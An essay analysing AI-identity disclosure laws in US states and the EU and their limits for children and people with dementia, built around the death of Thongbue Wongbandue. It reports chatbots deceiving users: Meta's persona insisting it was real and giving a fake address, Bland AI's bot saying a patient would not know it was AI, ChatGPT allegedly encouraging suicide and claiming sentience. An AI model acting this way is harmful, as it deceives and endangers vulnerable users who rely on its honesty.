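# The limits of AI disclosure laws for chatbot users who cannot understand them

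## How a notice is meant to protect a chatbot user

An AI-identity disclosure is a statement to a chatbot user that they are talking to an AI and not a human. Several US states now require operators, the companies that make chatbots available to users, to give this notice. The user must then work out what it implies. Relying on the user to do this is reasonable when the user is an alert adult, but more doubtful when the user is a young child or has dementia.

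Much of the concern is about companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) reports more than 40 million users for Replika and more than 25 million for Character.AI, both specialised companion services, and more than 150 million for My AI, Snapchat's chatbot. It also cites a Stanford study of 1,006 students who used Replika, 90% of whom reported loneliness, compared with 53% of US college students generally. More than 63% of the students in the study felt that the companion had eased their loneliness or anxiety.

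### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef from Piscataway, New Jersey, died on 28 March 2025, three days after he fell while hurrying to catch a train to New York. He was going to meet "Big sis Billie", a chatbot that Meta ran on Facebook Messenger. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reconstructed the case for Reuters from the family's account and the chat transcripts.

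Bue, as his friends called him, had a stroke on his 68th birthday, in 2017. He recovered physically, but his family say he never regained the focus to work in a professional kitchen or even cook at home. Facebook became his main social outlet beyond his wife and children. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had recently got lost walking in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, booked a dementia screening, but the first free appointment was three months away. In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), the reporter described symptoms that were starting to look like dementia, though no doctor had yet confirmed it.

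The general term for what the family described is cognitive impairment, a lasting or fluctuating loss of memory, reasoning or judgement. It is different from lacking decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, retain and weigh the information needed for a particular decision. Capacity depends on the decision as well as the person, so someone may be able to choose what to eat but unable to judge a stranger's invitation. Horwitz's account mentions no assessment of Bue's capacity to decide on this trip.

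The conversation was only about a thousand words long and began when Bue typed the letter "T", apparently by accident. He first addressed Billie as a sister and invited her to visit. His messages were often garbled, and he explained that he had had a stroke and was confused. The chatbot's replies became romantic, describing feelings "beyond just sisterly love" and proposing a meeting. Bue hesitated, suggesting that they meet before anything else, and then repeatedly asked for assurance that Billie was real. One reply was "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked where she lived, the chatbot generated an address, 123 Main Street, Apartment 404, New York, and a door code.

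Bue's family spent 25 March trying to keep him at home. Linda reminded him that he no longer knew anyone in the city. She put their daughter Julie on the phone, took him on an errand to the hardware store and finally hid his phone. Their son called the police. They told Linda they could not stop Bue from leaving, but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. He set off at 8.45 that evening with a roller bag and fell near a parking lot on a Rutgers University campus, about two miles away. The family learned who the friend in New York was only the next day, when they opened Messenger.

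Bue's screen carried two AI labels. The text "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate" appeared at the top of the chat, but Billie's first few messages pushed it out of view. The letters "AI" stayed beneath Billie's name throughout, in a smaller font. A blue check mark, which Meta says signals that a profile is authentic, appeared next to the profile picture.

Meta declined to comment on the death and did not answer Horwitz's questions about why it let chatbots tell users they were real people. It said the chatbot was not Kendall Jenner, the celebrity whose likeness it had used for an earlier version of the persona, and did not claim to be her. A spokesman confirmed the authenticity of Meta's internal content standards, a document of more than 200 pages that placed no restriction on chatbots claiming to be real or proposing to meet. Four months after the death,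 Meta's personas still told a Reuters reporter who tried them that they were real people and invited the reporter to meet.

In a statement quoted by Suggest, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, responded by urging every state to require disclosure as New York did. Yet Bue had two AI labels in front of him, at least for a time. They might have failed because of what a notice requires of its reader.

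### Five steps from the screen to the decision

Psychologists have studied for decades how product warnings work. Their communication–human information processing (C-HIP) model traces a warning from its source to the person who receives it, then through the stages of that person's response. Mayhorn and Wogalter's *Preface to the Special Issue* lists these stages as attention (catching it, then holding it), comprehension and memory, beliefs and attitudes, motivation, and behaviour. A block at any stage can end the process. The model also applies to on-screen messages. A post in Communications of the ACM recounts how Serge Egelman, then a doctoral student, used it to study computer security warnings that people habitually dismiss.

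The model, adapted to a chatbot, has five steps. The user must see the notice, understand it, believe it even if the chatbot's messages contradict it, remember it, and act on it.

The positions of Meta's two labels are documented, but there is no record of whether Bue read either of them, and research on warnings gives some reason to doubt that he did. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) reports that warnings work best close to the hazard in both time and space, and that large print, strong contrast and colour help people notice them. Meta's fuller notice was near the greeting and far from the invitation, and the one that stayed in view was two small letters. People also pay less attention to warnings in familiar surroundings. Bue had used Facebook for years, often messaging friends in Thailand late into the night, and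 Billie's messages appeared in the same inbox, just above those from family and friends.

The notice "Messages are generated by AI" describes only the messages. To understand what it implies, a reader has to work out for himself that there is no woman, no apartment and nobody waiting. When Julie looked at the phone and told her mother that Billie was an AI, Linda, a former nurse whose own memory was not in question, first responded, "It's a what?" She understood a moment later, with her daughter beside her. Her reaction suggests that the term "AI" means less to some people than the notice's designers assume, though it is not evidence of what Bue understood.

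Meta's text was also incomplete by the standards of warning research. Wogalter and colleagues identify four parts of an effective warning: a signal word such as "caution", a description of the hazard, the consequences of ignoring it, and an instruction for avoiding it. Meta's text included only the hazard, which was inaccurate or inappropriate messages. Some people will not understand even a warning that passes formal testing, since the US standard for safety signs requires only 85% of the general population to understand a symbol.

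The transcripts are most informative about whether Bue believed the label. He asked more than once whether Billie was real, and each time he could have learned the truth from the reply. Instead, the chatbot contradicted the label, and its answer had the advantage of being recent, personal and a direct response to his question. The blue check mark also suggested that Billie was real. Julie told Horwitz that without the false answer, her father would probably have been deterred from believing that someone was waiting for him in New York. That is plausible, but nobody can now check it. It is also uncertain what Bue was asking. He may have feared a hoax or a swindler, as his wife did, without ever considering that Billie might be software.

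A user has to remember a notice shown at the top of a chat until they make the decision it is meant to inform. Bue's decision stretched over a whole day of packing, errands and argument, and he was without his phone for part of it. In their review, Wogalter and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who remembered a warning were more likely to comply with it. They advise keeping warnings for older adults brief because short-term memory declines with age. The transcripts cannot show what Bue remembered, but his confusion in the preceding months makes it fairly likely that he forgot any notice he had taken in. Repeating the notice could help, but Wogalter and colleagues also found that people notice a warning less the more often they see it.

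Even if Bue had seen, understood, believed and remembered the notice, he would still have had to act on it by cancelling his trip. His family warned him in person for hours that day, and he left anyway. But they feared a robbery and did not know that Billie was a chatbot, so their failure is weak evidence about whether learning this would have stopped him. It does show how firmly he had decided to go by then.

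The transcripts show that the labels existed, that the chatbot's messages contradicted them, and that Bue asked for an address and accepted the one he received. He very likely believed Billie was a living woman. The step at which the notice failed him is unknown, and it may have failed at several.

A notice protects a user only if all five steps succeed, so it can fail many users even when each step works for most of them. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that each step works for 90% of users and that success at one step has no bearing on success at another. The notice then protects 59% of users (0.9⁵). If each step works for 60%, it protects 8%. Making the notice impossible to miss, so that everyone passes the first step, would raise that 8% only to 13%.

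Poor memory and poor comprehension often occur in the same people, so failures at different steps overlap, and more users get through all five steps than multiplying the success rates implies. In the extreme case, where the same 40% of users fail at every step, the notice protects the other 60%. That is a much larger share, but the users left unprotected would be those with the most severe difficulties.

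### Users who know that it is an AI

All of this assumes that the danger lies in mistaking a chatbot for a person, as it did for Bue. In other cases, the user knew, or had every reason to know, that they were talking to software, and came to harm anyway.

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His family's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT gave him advice on suicide over months of conversation and kept him from reaching out to people close to him (Fortune, 2025). Neither side needs to suppose that he thought ChatGPT was human, since OpenAI openly sells it as an AI. With another ChatGPT user, Shamblin, the fact that it was a machine was a running joke. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), a study of chatbot language that draws on the court filings, quotes messages in which ChatGPT joked about "hollerin' in binary", so a notice that it was an AI would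 have given Shamblin no new information.

Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human feelings, thoughts or intentions to something that is not human, lies between ignorance and clear knowledge. It is easily triggered. The reporter on the Wongbandue case told Hendrix that even researchers who study digital companions slip into calling them "he" or "she". A lawsuit over the death of Joe Ceccanti, also quoted in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, alleges a stronger form, in which ChatGPT led him to believe it was a sentient being called SEL, trapped in a box from which he could free her. Someone who believes this can still accept the notice "you are talking to an AI", because it rules out only that the chatbot is human, not that it is conscious, in love or in danger.

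*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) finds a similar belief behind two earlier deaths. A Belgian man took his own life in 2023 after offering to sacrifice himself if a chatbot named Eliza would save the planet. A 14-year-old boy in Florida died in 2024 after a Character.AI persona had urged him to "come home". The paper argues that both must have believed, at least implicitly, that the chatbot could understand them and keep a promise. That inference rests on a few reported lines, and a person can speak earnestly to a fictional character without deciding what the character is. Character.AI told Horwitz that it prominently informs users that its personas are not real people. According to Browning, Google and Character.AI settled a lawsuit by the boy's mother in a deal that Reuters reported in January 2026.

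*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes users through their chat logs, which give a closer view than court filings. One user came to believe in telepathic contact with a conscious chatbot and ran experiments to test the theory. Another declared love for the chatbot and died by suicide while exchanging messages with it. A notice could succeed at all five steps in establishing that the chatbot was a machine without reducing the harm to users like the experimenter, who had a theory about what kind of mind the machine had.

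It is uncertain how many cases involve users who never grasp that they are talking to an AI and how many involve users who know. The largest of these collections, *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), gathers 185 reports of harm, about half of them first-hand. Delusions appear in 102 and compulsive use in 24. Such a collection cannot show how common harm is among all users. Nor does a diagnosis of delusion show what the person took the chatbot to be, because a grandiose belief can grow out of conversations with a supposed human or a supposed superintelligence. Compulsive use is easier to classify, because a person can meet the study's definition while knowing that the chatbot is a machine. The definition requires impaired control, along with either putting the chatbot before other activities or continuing despite recognised harm.

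## The case for requiring chatbots to say they are AI

Supporters of notice laws object to letting someone believe that a chatbot is a person. People decide what to confide and whom to trust partly on the basis of who is asking, so a company that hides this interferes with their decisions even if nothing bad follows. Supporters can accept that some users come to harm even when they know they are talking to software. In its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the European Commission makes a similar case for disclosure, citing personal autonomy and human dignity as well as the need to help people judge how far to trust what they read.

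Disclosure should also make deception harder. Software can keep up thousands of conversations at once, while a human impostor can manage only a few. In its analysis of a California bill, *Companion chatbots* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a test of Bland AI's customer-service bot, which had instructions to disclose that it was an AI. During a mock call from a dermatology office, the testers suggested that a patient might feel uncomfortable talking to a machine, and the bot replied that she "won't even know she's talking to an AI agent". A disclosure law will not stop a swindler who is already breaking other laws, but it can penalize an identifiable business such as Bland AI.

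A notice requires only a line of text or a spoken sentence, and a regulator can check for it by opening the app. Finding out whether a chatbot fosters dependence would require transcripts, experts and probably a lawsuit. An operator that gives everyone the same notice doesn't need to know its users' ages or whether they are ill, so nobody has to give up any privacy.

An adult who has read the notice can keep using the chatbot. Many will want to, given that most of the Replika users in the Stanford study felt the companion had eased their loneliness or anxiety. Banning companions would deny everyone that relief to protect some users.

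Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, goes further and argues that notices help even people who already know they are talking to an AI. He told Gothamist (*NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, 2025) that these people still start to treat the chatbot as human, and that a reminder "interrupts that process". Experiments can test this psychological claim, but Bores offered no evidence for it. If it is right, notices have some value for users like Shamblin, who joked with ChatGPT about its being a machine.

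### What the laws require

California's 2018 bot law prohibits using an automated account to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only if whoever uses the bot intends to deceive in order to sell something or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law firm DLA Piper observes in *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) that this intent may often be hard to prove. The law does not cover a chatbot that only keeps someone company. On DLA Piper's reading, federal consumer law also requires a company to disclose a chatbot if customers would not expect one and knowing about it would be likely to affect their choices.

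Maine's law has no intent requirement. The Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* (2025) prohibit a business from using a chatbot in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless the business gives a clear and conspicuous notice. Plaintiffs need not prove that anyone was fooled. Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* points out that the law, which took effect in September 2025, does not specify when a business must give the notice or how often it must repeat it.

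Under the Utah Legislature's *Required disclosures* (2025), a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction usually has to disclose it only if the consumer makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to know whether a human or an AI is replying. Members of regulated occupations must disclose it without being asked in high-risk interactions, which the law firm Alston & Bird describes as those in which the professional collects sensitive information or gives advice that someone may rely on for a significant decision. The firm puts the maximum civil penalty at $2,500 per violation. Counsel Stack's *Safe harbor* (2026) reproduces a provision that protects a business from enforcement if its AI identifies itself from the outset.

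Utah's rule for ordinary transactions suits consumers who already suspect they are talking to an AI. Bue asked Billie whether she was real, but a court might not treat that as an unambiguous question about AI, and he was not buying anything.

New York was the first of these states to regulate companion chatbots specifically, in a law that took effect on 5 November 2025. The operator must tell users that they are "not communicating with a human". The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires this notice at the beginning of any interaction, though no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The law makes no exception for cases where it is obvious that the chatbot is not human, and users get the notice whatever their age or state of mind.

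The law covers only AI companions, which AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) defines as systems that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. It exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. The operator of a general-purpose assistant could argue that this exemption applies, even if some users confide in the assistant for months.

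The three-hour interval is also long compared with ordinary use. The Assembly committee puts average use of Character.AI at around two hours a day. Someone who spent those two hours in one sitting would see the opening notice but not the first reminder.

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), also known as SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to give a clear and conspicuous notice that a chatbot is AI if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into believing it was human. For a user "that the operator knows is a minor", the operator must disclose the AI in every case and repeat the notice at least every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break. California has since moved to replace the rules for minors. The law's exclusions are narrower than New York's. They cover bots "used only for" customer service, productivity and similar purposes,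 so an assistant that also provides companionship has a weaker claim to be exempt.

Twelve states had companion chatbot laws by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require disclosure and a procedure for detecting suicidal users and referring them to crisis services. All but New York's and Rhode Island's add protections for minors, and several prohibit a chatbot from claiming to be human, at least to a minor. *AI Chatbots* (2026), by JCOTS, a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, gives a broader count of 16 states with chatbot laws of some kind by the end of July.

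In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers nearly every AI system that people converse with, whether or not it is a companion chatbot. The text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, requires providers to design such systems so that people learn they are interacting with an AI "at the latest at the time of the first interaction", unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The article also exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime.

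| Law | Who must receive a notice | When and how often | What excuses the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2018 | People dealing with a bot in a sale or election | Not specified | No intent to mislead |
| Maine | Consumers in trade and commerce | Not specified | A reasonable consumer would not take the chatbot for a human |
| Utah | Consumers who ask; clients of regulated professionals in high-risk interactions | On request; for professionals, at the start | No clear question; AI identified itself from the outset |
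| New York | Every user of an AI companion | At the start (at most daily), then at least every three hours | The system is outside the definition |
| SB 243, users in general | Users of a companion chatbot | Not specified | The chatbot would not mislead a reasonable person |
| SB 243, known minors | Users the operator knows to be minors | At least every three hours in a continuing interaction | The operator does not know that the user is a minor |
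| EU, Article 50 | Anyone interacting directly with an AI system | By the first interaction | Obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person |

### Users who are not the reasonable person

SB 243 was stricter when introduced. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2025 analysis, also titled *Companion chatbots* (2025), describes a notice to every user at the start of every interaction and every three hours after that. The July version of the bill kept this rule. By September, legislators had limited the general notice to chatbots that would mislead a reasonable person, according to a floor analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025).

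The reasonable-person condition has a sensible purpose. Operators cannot examine each user's mind, so they need a standard they can apply in advance, and people who are told what they already know learn to skip notices. But suppose a man with dementia opens an app that its maker advertises everywhere as an AI girlfriend. Even if he is convinced that a woman is writing to him, the operator may owe him no notice, because a reasonable person would know it was an AI. The test protects him only if the chatbot would also fool a reasonable person.

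A court could soften this by borrowing from US consumer protection law, under which regulators and courts judge a practice aimed at a particular group, such as children or the elderly, by its likely effect on a reasonable member of that group. However, SB 243 does not tell courts to do this, and an operator that sells to the general public has not targeted a particular group. An operator also weakens its defence if its chatbot insists on being human, since "I'm REAL" might mislead a reasonable person too.

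Children do better under SB 243, because the operator must give the notice to any user it knows is a minor, however obvious the AI is. But a 12-year-old who signs up as an adult gets only the conditional notice unless the operator learns the truth some other way. Neither the New York nor the California law has an equivalent category for adults with cognitive impairment, even where the operator knows about the impairment. This matters less for the notice in New York, where everyone gets it. A White House order discourages states from passing onerous AI laws but exempts child safety, and JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors because of that exemption.

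As written, the EU exception looks similar. Frei and Sparzynski, two legal scholars, warned in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions* (2025) that providers of well-known systems such as ChatGPT might claim it on the grounds that everybody knows they are AI. They argued that providers might also claim it for people who build their own companion on a platform like Character.AI.

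The Commission's guidelines, which came out ten months later, leave little room for that. A provider must first identify everyone who is reasonably likely to use the system, and then ask how well informed and observant an average member of that audience is. The expected level falls if the audience includes children, elderly people or people with disabilities, but a few thousand users with dementia would barely shift the average for a chatbot with millions of users. The guidelines also set a stricter condition, which is that a provider cannot rely on the exception if the system is open to the general public, including vulnerable people to whom it is less obvious that they are dealing with AI. General awareness that chatbots exist is not enough either. The examples that do qualify are mostly specialised, such as a coding assistant open only to professional developers.

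Under this reading, Article 50 requires providers to notify almost every user of a consumer chatbot, including those who are neither well informed nor observant. But the Commission's guidelines are not binding. The Act still refers to a reasonably well-informed person, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what that means. A provider could argue in court that the Commission has replaced the Act's test with a different one.

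### Age and disability in the EU rules

The AI Act addresses the needs of vulnerable users in two places. Under Recital 132, part of the explanatory preamble, those who implement the disclosure duty should take account of people who are vulnerable "due to their age or disability" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 132*), to the extent that the system is intended to interact with them. The recital also calls for accessible formats for people with disabilities. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty of its own. The binding provision, in Article 50, says only that the information must conform to "the applicable accessibility requirements".

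The Commission reads the word "applicable" to mean that the provision adds nothing to accessibility duties under other EU laws, so a provider outside those laws gains no new accessibility duty from Article 50. Accessibility is also easier to define for sensory impairments than for impairments of memory or judgement. A screen reader can read a notice aloud to a blind user, but no comparable device can make someone with advanced dementia remember it.

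The Commission takes a more demanding view of the recital, replacing "intended" with "intended or reasonably likely", so a chatbot for the general public has to allow for vulnerable users even if its provider never sought them. Notices for children must be child-friendly and easy to understand. A footnote adds that children who are part of the target audience must receive the information gradually, so that they retain as much as possible. For vulnerable groups generally, the aim is "full understanding". The guidelines set no test of whether a user has reached it, so a regulator would probably judge the wording and placement of the notice instead.

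The Commission considers one notice before the first interaction usually enough, but thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, such as AI companions and conversations with children, elderly people or people with disabilities. It recommends simply worded notices placed near the box where the user types, and rejects notices that appear only in terms and conditions. The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks about its nature or the user seems confused about it.

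Bue's conversation met both of those last conditions, since he asked Billie whether she was real and told her that he was confused. He lived in New Jersey and the Act did not yet apply, but under the Commission's reading the reply "I'm REAL" would be very hard to defend. A truthful answer to his question also has an advantage over a banner for a user with a poor memory, because it comes when he wants to know.

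### Whether a US state may compel the notice

The First Amendment limits the government's power both to silence companies and to make them speak. Industry groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, opposed SB 243, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledged that the disclosures the bill requires raise free speech issues.

The leading precedent for disclosure requirements is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to add this. A state may compel a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its own services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.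 This test is much easier to pass than the strict scrutiny that courts usually apply when a government dictates what someone must say.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited the disclosures a state can require. California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about the state's free or low-cost services, including abortion. Unlicensed centres had to disclose that they had no medical licence. The Court ruled against both requirements, five to four. The first fell outside *Zauderer* because it concerned the state's services, not the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic. The second probably failed even *Zauderer*'s easier test, because California had shown only a hypothetical harm and the rule would have forced centres to fill their advertisements with a government statement in up to 13 languages. The majority added that it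 was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

A bare AI notice fits *Zauderer* well because it is a true and rarely disputed statement about the operator's own product. A state can answer the charge that the harm is hypothetical with at least one documented case, Bue's death. An operator's best reply is probably that *Zauderer* concerns commercial speech, and that a companion chatbot's messages are closer to interactive fiction than to advertising. A court that agreed might examine repeated notices that interrupt a story more strictly than a single label at the start.

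Longer notices carry more legal risk. An earlier bill in the New York State Senate would have required operators to state, in bold capitals, that the companion was a computer program "unable to feel human emotion". A North Carolina proposal that Frei and Sparzynski favour would have companions disclose that they are not sentient and do not experience emotions such as love. Most people would accept both statements, but a challenger would point out that claims about machine consciousness are more open to dispute than the claim that a chatbot is not human. The enacted New York law requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human. That wording is harder to challenge, but it gives no new information to users who already know that they are talking to a machine. The longer notices would do more for these users, for example by contradicting a belief that a conscious being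 is trapped inside the chatbot.

### Penalties and enforcement

New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for a missing notice, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund. California lets injured users sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. They must show that the violation caused their injury, which is hard when they might have ignored the notice anyway. In the EU, national market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may file a complaint.

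There is little evidence of how regulators use these powers. DLA Piper's comparison of state laws in January 2026 mentions no case under any of them, including the 2018 bot law, which had been in force for more than six years. However, the comparison is a client briefing rather than a search of court records, and a regulator can settle a matter with a letter that never becomes public. The companion laws are also new. As of December 2026, New York's has been in force for 13 months, SB 243 for 11 and Article 50 for four. Rules are still being developed elsewhere, including in Colorado, where Tobey and colleagues report that the attorney general proposed a set in August.

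It is easy to check whether a notice appears on the screen. The conditional rules also require a judgement about whether a chatbot would mislead a reasonable person, or whether its nature is obvious to its likely audience, and an operator can contest that judgement. New York's unconditional rule therefore keeps the simplicity that supporters claim for notices, which the conditional rules partly lose.

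### What a notice can do for those able to use it

An alert adult has a good chance of completing all five steps from screen to decision if they see a plain notice and understand the word "AI", and the chatbot doesn't contradict the notice. That person can then decline to send money, check medical advice elsewhere, or enjoy the conversation knowing it is with an AI. Without the notice, they would have to guess, and the Commission observes that guessing is getting harder. Supporters can use this to answer critics who call notices useless altogether, not just for certain users.

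Even a small proportion of users can also be a large number of people. Browning reported that Snapchat's My AI had more than 150 million users. If one in a hundred, or 1.5 million people, mistook it for a person, a notice that corrected half of them would have helped 750,000. Both fractions are invented, but a notice is cheap enough that it does not need a high success rate to justify its cost.

A label can also inform people other than the user. Bue's family did not know that his friend in New York was a chatbot until they opened Messenger the day after he left. If a prominent label had stayed on the screen, anyone who picked up his phone would have seen it. Linda and Julie could have understood it and acted on it, but only if they had looked at the phone before he left.

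## The case against relying on notices and reminders

Critics of disclosure laws argue that a notice can do harm when it fails. Supporters can accept a low success rate because notices are cheap, but this assumes that a failed notice is harmless. The critics' argument began with mortgages, surgery and consumer contracts, before companion chatbots existed.

### Why mandated disclosure often fails

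In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider examined laws that require a lender, doctor or seller to give standard information to a less experienced person. They found several hundred such statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois alone. They concluded from research on how these laws work in practice that mandated disclosure generally fails to achieve its goals. Ben-Shahar later wrote in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

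To benefit from a disclosure, a person has to obtain the information, understand it and use it, and many people fail at one of these steps. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a survey in which fewer than 1% of patients knew the rating of their hospital or surgeon, and research in which four in ten patients could not follow directions for taking medicine on an empty stomach. Simpler wording is only a partial remedy. One careful attempt at a plain guide for prostate cancer patients was written at a seventh-grade reading level, which is still too hard for roughly half the population.

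Notices also compete for people's time. The two professors describe an imaginary consumer, Chris, who reads every disclosure he meets in a day, from the sticker on the toaster cord to the terms of an online gift registry. He has little time left for the decisions he cares about. A lawmaker who considers one notice in isolation will overlook the total time that notices take.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's most serious objection, for vulnerable chatbot users, is that disclosure "helps least those who need help most". Educated and well-off people are better at finding information and acting on it. According to a review they quote, medical patients with less education tended to understand less, and older patients tended to remember less.

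This evidence applies only partly to chatbots, because much of it concerns long documents and an AI-identity disclosure can be one short sentence. Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that very simple information sometimes works. Restaurants in Los Angeles County must display a hygiene grade in the window, and the grades seem to have influenced diners and led restaurants to clean up. But a grade helps with only one decision, whether to eat there. "You are talking to an AI" is just as easy to read, but it doesn't help a lonely person decide whether to keep talking, or a confused person decide whether to catch a train.

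Disclosure can also change how the discloser behaves. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), in which Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had volunteers estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were high. These advisers exaggerated more when their conflict of interest was disclosed, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. An adviser may feel entitled to exaggerate more once the listener has been warned, and also has a motive to do so because the warning makes the listener wary.

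A chatbot operator could have the same motive. If a notice makes users more guarded, warmer replies might win them back. But the experiment studied individuals rather than companies, and an AI-identity disclosure doesn't reveal the operator's interest in keeping the user talking. Nobody seems to have shown that chatbots became more manipulative after a notice law took effect.

### Simpler and better-timed notices

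In *TMI?*, a review of the book that grew out of this argument, Bubb (2015) replied that the two professors had discredited only disclosures that supply facts for careful deliberation. Other disclosures work through quick, intuitive reactions. After Starbucks posted calorie counts, the average purchase contained 6% fewer calories, although customers' knowledge of the counts did not measurably improve. One study estimated that Canada's graphic cigarette labels cut smoking rates by 12% to 20%. Bubb wants lawmakers to test which disclosures work instead of presuming against all of them.

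A picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette pack takes less memory and reasoning to understand than a paragraph of statistics, which matters for people with cognitive impairment. An equivalent for a chatbot is harder to think of. A plainly mechanical voice might work, but it would change the product as well as the label.

Bubb also points out that vivid warnings have the drawback of pushing everyone in the same direction. He calculates from survey data that only 41.5% of smokers underestimated their risk of dying from smoking. A frightening label moves those smokers closer to the truth but tends to move the rest further from it. A forceful reminder that a chatbot is a machine could likewise help users who have mistaken it for a person but unsettle those who haven't.

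Other defenders of notices would change when they appear. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research, suggests that a single notice may not prevent attachment, and that companion chatbots may need reminders during emotionally charged exchanges, combined with limits on the interaction. Oduro (2026) makes a similar recommendation in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, written for the research institute Data & Society, even though the institute's researchers found that the users they spoke to "were not confused" about what chatbots are. Oduro wants reminders to cover a system's limitations, its risks to mental health and the signs of dependence.

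Users who already know they are talking to an AI could still learn something new from a reminder like that. But there is more in it to understand and remember, so it would suit a worried adult better than a young child or someone with dementia.

### The argument that reminders can backfire

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media, object to the regular reminders that New York requires for everyone and California requires for known minors. Their opinion paper, published on 18 February 2026 in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, bases its argument on existing research and does not report a trial of reminders. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts if operators word and time them carefully. By contrast, the American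 Psychological Association's health advisory encourages developers to build in regular reminders, according to The State News's *AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand* (2026).

The argument, as Campos-Castillo explained it in an interview with Higley (2026), *How to signal chatbots aren't human*, starts from the claim that people become attached to chatbots even though they already know they aren't human. Data & Society's interviews and studies of companion users support this well. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analyses a Reddit community and finds that its discussions of romance centre on real emotions towards partners that members understand to be artificial. Most of the Replika users in *Digital Companionship* (2025) described bonds like those with humans, or stronger. They still didn't grant the chatbot "genuine" humanlike status, and one valued the "right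 to turn Replika off".

These studies cover people who know they are using AI companions. Someone in Bue's position would be unlikely to join a forum about AI boyfriends. The studies therefore show that knowing a companion is an AI does not prevent attachment, but they can't show how many users don't know, and they give no reason to withhold a notice from those users.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also argue that reminders could increase dependence. Many people confide in a chatbot because they believe that, unlike a person, it will not judge them, tease them or turn others against them. A reminder that no human is listening might therefore encourage them to confide more, and confiding strengthens attachment.

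Users do have a motive for confiding in chatbots. In *An Overview of Chatbot-Based Mobile Mental Health Apps*, a study of user reviews, one reviewer liked having an AI to talk to because it avoided "overburdening my friends or family", and described being able to check in 20 times a day. Campos-Castillo cites decades of research on sharing intimate details as evidence that confiding affects attachment. Participants in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) expressed dependency after they had confided in a chatbot and received support, but their accounts cannot show whether the dependency came from confiding, from the support, or from the troubles that led them to confide.

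The idea that a reminder makes users confide more lacks evidence. It is also hard to square with the claim that users already know they are talking to a chatbot, because a reminder that tells them nothing new seems to give them no reason to change what they confide. Most likely, people lose sight of the fact during a conversation and the reminder brings it back to mind. But Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman, defends reminders for that same reason. If both sides accept that a reminder can change what a user is thinking about, they disagree only about whether the user then pulls back or confides more, and an experiment could settle that.

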